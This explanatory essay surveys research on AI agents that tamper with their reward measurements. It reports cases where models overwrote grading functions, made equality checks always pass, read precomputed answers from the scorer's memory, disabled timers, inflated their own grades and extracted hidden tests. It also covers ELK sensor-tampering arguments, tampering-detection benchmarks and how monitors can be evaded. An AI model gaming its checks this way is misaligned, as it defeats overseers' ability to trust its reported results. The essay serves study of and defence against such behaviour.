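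Requiring all sensors to agree forces an agent to corrupt every one to fake a success, but a single broken sensor then blocks the reward for honest work. Suppose each sensor misses a real success 5% of the time, independently of the others. Seven sensors then all confirm a real success only 70% of the time, while a majority of 13 fails to confirm one about once in a million times. Faking a success requires corrupting seven sensors under either rule, at a total cost of 1.05. Using seven sensors instead of 13 therefore saves six sensors but leaves about 30% of honest successes unrewarded.

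A permanently broken sensor does more damage. If it always reads 0, an agent that does the task earns no reward unless it also corrupts that sensor, in which case it earns 1. Training would then teach the agent to tamper even though it does the task.

### Adding sensors the AI doesn't know about

AI safety researchers have already discussed using more sensors to catch tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may contain information about the tampering, because it needs that information to predict the footage, but the footage doesn't show it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

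The usual example is a diamond in a vault with a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing it still in place in front of the lens. A second camera at another angle would reveal the screen. But if the thief replaces the diamond with a good copy, the copy will look real on every camera, and this takes the same effort however many cameras there are.

*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its 2021 report, examines refinements that other researchers suggested. One is to hold some sensors back. The developers never ask the model to predict these sensors, but show their readings to the people whose answers train it to report what happened. The extra readings are meant to expose tampering that the other sensors miss.

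The objection is that the model may learn to report what a person who saw all the sensors would conclude, instead of the truth. It might notice the hidden sensors, or infer from the developers' past habits where they probably are. Predicting all the readings then takes little more work than predicting one. The work per sensor falls as the designers add sensors, so the total may never outweigh the reward.

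A related proposal trains the model to predict the reading of any sensor described to it, so that people can ask about thousands of sensors they never installed. But the training data come only from sensors that existed. If the model can distinguish real sensors from imaginary ones, it may treat the description of an imaginary sensor as evidence of an unusual situation and make a prediction that has little to do with what the sensor would have shown. And if the AI searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds, the correct prediction for an imaginary sensor may be the tampered reading.

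People could also run new experiments after the AI has acted, perhaps designed by another AI. But an experiment could itself do the tampering, so a suspicious result is weak evidence of earlier tampering unless exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering. The Center gives a case where exposing it takes more. Suppose an AI can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to expose. If it spends 2,100 steps, exposing the tampering takes 200, but a crude new attempt takes only 110. The most thoroughly falsified situation would then look safer than an honest one.

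The Center claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Hidden sensors may well catch an agent that can't find them. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post, describes a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's skill. The earliest readings serve as a trusted sensor, so if the thief put up the screen before the first reading, no real reading of the diamond exists and no method can distinguish the screen from the real diamond.

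### Data sets of faked measurements

In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built test data for cases in which every measurement is false. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* contains four data sets. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer:

| Data set | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
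| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in a list after two pieces of code have altered it? | The list's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and its printed contents | Code from 29 simple templates |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in a story make its target profit? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transactions | Stories in simple English |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten version has three features, such as a reference to a film | Texts with a limited set of conditions |
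| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Five to ten tests | Programs of at most four lines |

In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth, as they would if people understood the examples well enough to rule out tampering. The untrusted examples cover a wider range and include faked successes, in which every measurement reads yes when the true answer is no. In one example, the code removes a diamond, leaves a rock of the same hardness, and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the contents. All three measurements then falsely indicate that the diamond is there, so a rule that requires them to agree accepts them.

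The detection methods therefore look inside a model instead of comparing readings. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, including faked ones. Their hope was that a model has to represent what really happened to the diamond in order to predict the readings. They then tried several ways of extracting that information without the true answers for the untrusted part:

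- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to separate trusted examples from examples whose measurements disagree. Disagreement shows that something interfered, and the classifier may also recognise interference that left every reading at yes.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains the classifier to separate trusted successes from all untrusted ones, on the guess that faked successes look stranger than real ones.
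- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the information about whether all the measurements read yes, and then trains the classifier on trusted examples.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model to predict whether all the measurements read yes, but leaves out the untrusted examples in which they do.

The score is the probability that a method ranks a random real success above a random faked one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Probing after concept erasure did better than exclusion fine-tuning on average, but its results varied more between versions of the data set. All four methods beat simple baselines.

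The other data sets were harder. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, while exclusion fine-tuning failed and one baseline ranked faked successes above real ones. On the text properties, probing for evidence of tampering again beat the baselines but did worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method improved much on the baselines. That data set is the closest to how developers train coding agents, and disagreement between its measurements does not prove tampering, because a program with an ordinary bug also passes some tests and fails others.

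These results are three years old, and the models had at most seven billion parameters. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data rather than training an agent to tamper, and nothing in the experiments tried to evade the detectors.

The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, learns from failed attempts in which only some readings are false. Training an agent could remove this evidence. Under a rule that all readings must agree, these attempts take effort for no reward, so training makes them rare and leaves mostly honest work and complete fakes. The researchers anticipated this problem and suggested having people write examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings.

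### Models that alter their own scores

More recent experiments use trained models. In November 2025, Africa and Ting studied the simplest case, a single measurement that the agent can corrupt without penalty. They prove that if an agent can always get the full reward of 1 by manipulation, and honest work earns at most r < 1, then manipulation is better by at least 1 − r at every step. This is because manipulating forever earns the largest possible total, while one step of honest work loses at least 1 − r and doesn't increase later rewards.

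They tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, doing simple arithmetic and summarising news articles. Each model trained for 500 rounds under one of three arrangements. In the first, the reward was an outside score. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

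When Llama summarised articles under the third arrangement, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the model that trained on the outside score. Its self-grades exceeded its outside scores by about 0.92, but the gap was about 0.55 even when the self-grades had no effect on the reward, so more than half of it was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews the gap was only about 0.20. Mistral kept a score of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and the manipulation together.

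Larger models have found their own ways to alter their scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3, an OpenAI model. In one, o3 replaced the function that graded its programs with one that always gave a perfect score. In another, it changed the equality check so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

A third task asked o3 for a fast program and measured whether its output was correct and how long it took to run. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the system had already calculated, and returned it. It also switched off the command that made the timer wait for the work to finish. The program therefore did well on both measurements without doing any of the work.

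METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second set, where it occurred in every run of one task. METR's possible explanations include that the model could read the whole scoring function in the second set and that those tasks were harder. Both fit the illustration, since reading the scoring function makes corruption easier and a harder task makes honest work take more effort.

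When o3 was asked whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered no all ten times. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. In a one-week project published later by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a similar task. When the prompt also said that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three of ten. The stated penalty may have deterred cheating, but ten runs are too few to show how reliable the effect is.

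METR warns that if developers train a model against a monitor that detects cheating, they also reward cheating that the monitor misses. The monitor becomes one more sensor for the agent to get past, as the simulated avatar did when it learned to move its blocks a little at a time. METR prefers using the monitor to find the loophole and then repairing the scoring function, which makes corruption harder without teaching the model to hide it.

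Hidden tests are the closest practical equivalent of held-back sensors. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. The researchers looked for cheating using hidden tests, a language model judge, and checks for edits to the test files. The judge detected clear cases very well, and the hidden tests added little. One likely reason is that honest programs with bugs also fail hidden tests, so a failure doesn't show that the agent cheated.

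### How cheating changes a capability estimate

By 2026 the problem was large enough to make a well-known measure of progress unusable for one model. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half of the time. On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

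| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed results can change the estimate a lot. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

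Hiding tests from an agent doesn't help if it can find out what they contain. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, which is hard to check from outside the company. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

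### One measurement or several

Most of these experiments don't test the protection that several independent sensors offer:

| Case | Measurements defeated | How |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown experiment | One | The model edited the checker or the problem file |
| Africa and Ting | One | The model chose its own grade |
| o3 and the grading function | One | The model replaced the function |
| o3 and the fast program | Two, correctness and time | Both ran within reach of the model's code |
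| GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests | Possibly many tests in one suite | The model's code revealed information about the suite |
| Redwood's data sets | Three to ten | The researchers wrote the faked examples |

The fast program is the closest case to a trained agent corrupting several independent sensors. It used a different trick against each measurement, but both tricks worked because the model's code ran inside the scoring program. Running the code in a separate process, with a clock outside it, would probably have stopped both. The diamond examples contain separate attacks on separate measurements, but no agent found them.

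None of these cases shows a trained agent defeating several measurements that had no weakness in common. This is weak evidence that agents can't, because the scoring systems rarely gave them separate sensors to defeat. A direct test would put five checks on five separately protected systems, train an agent on their majority vote, and count the corrupted checks in each attempt. If the illustration is right, the agent will mostly corrupt either none or at least three, and attempts that corrupt one or two will disappear as training continues.
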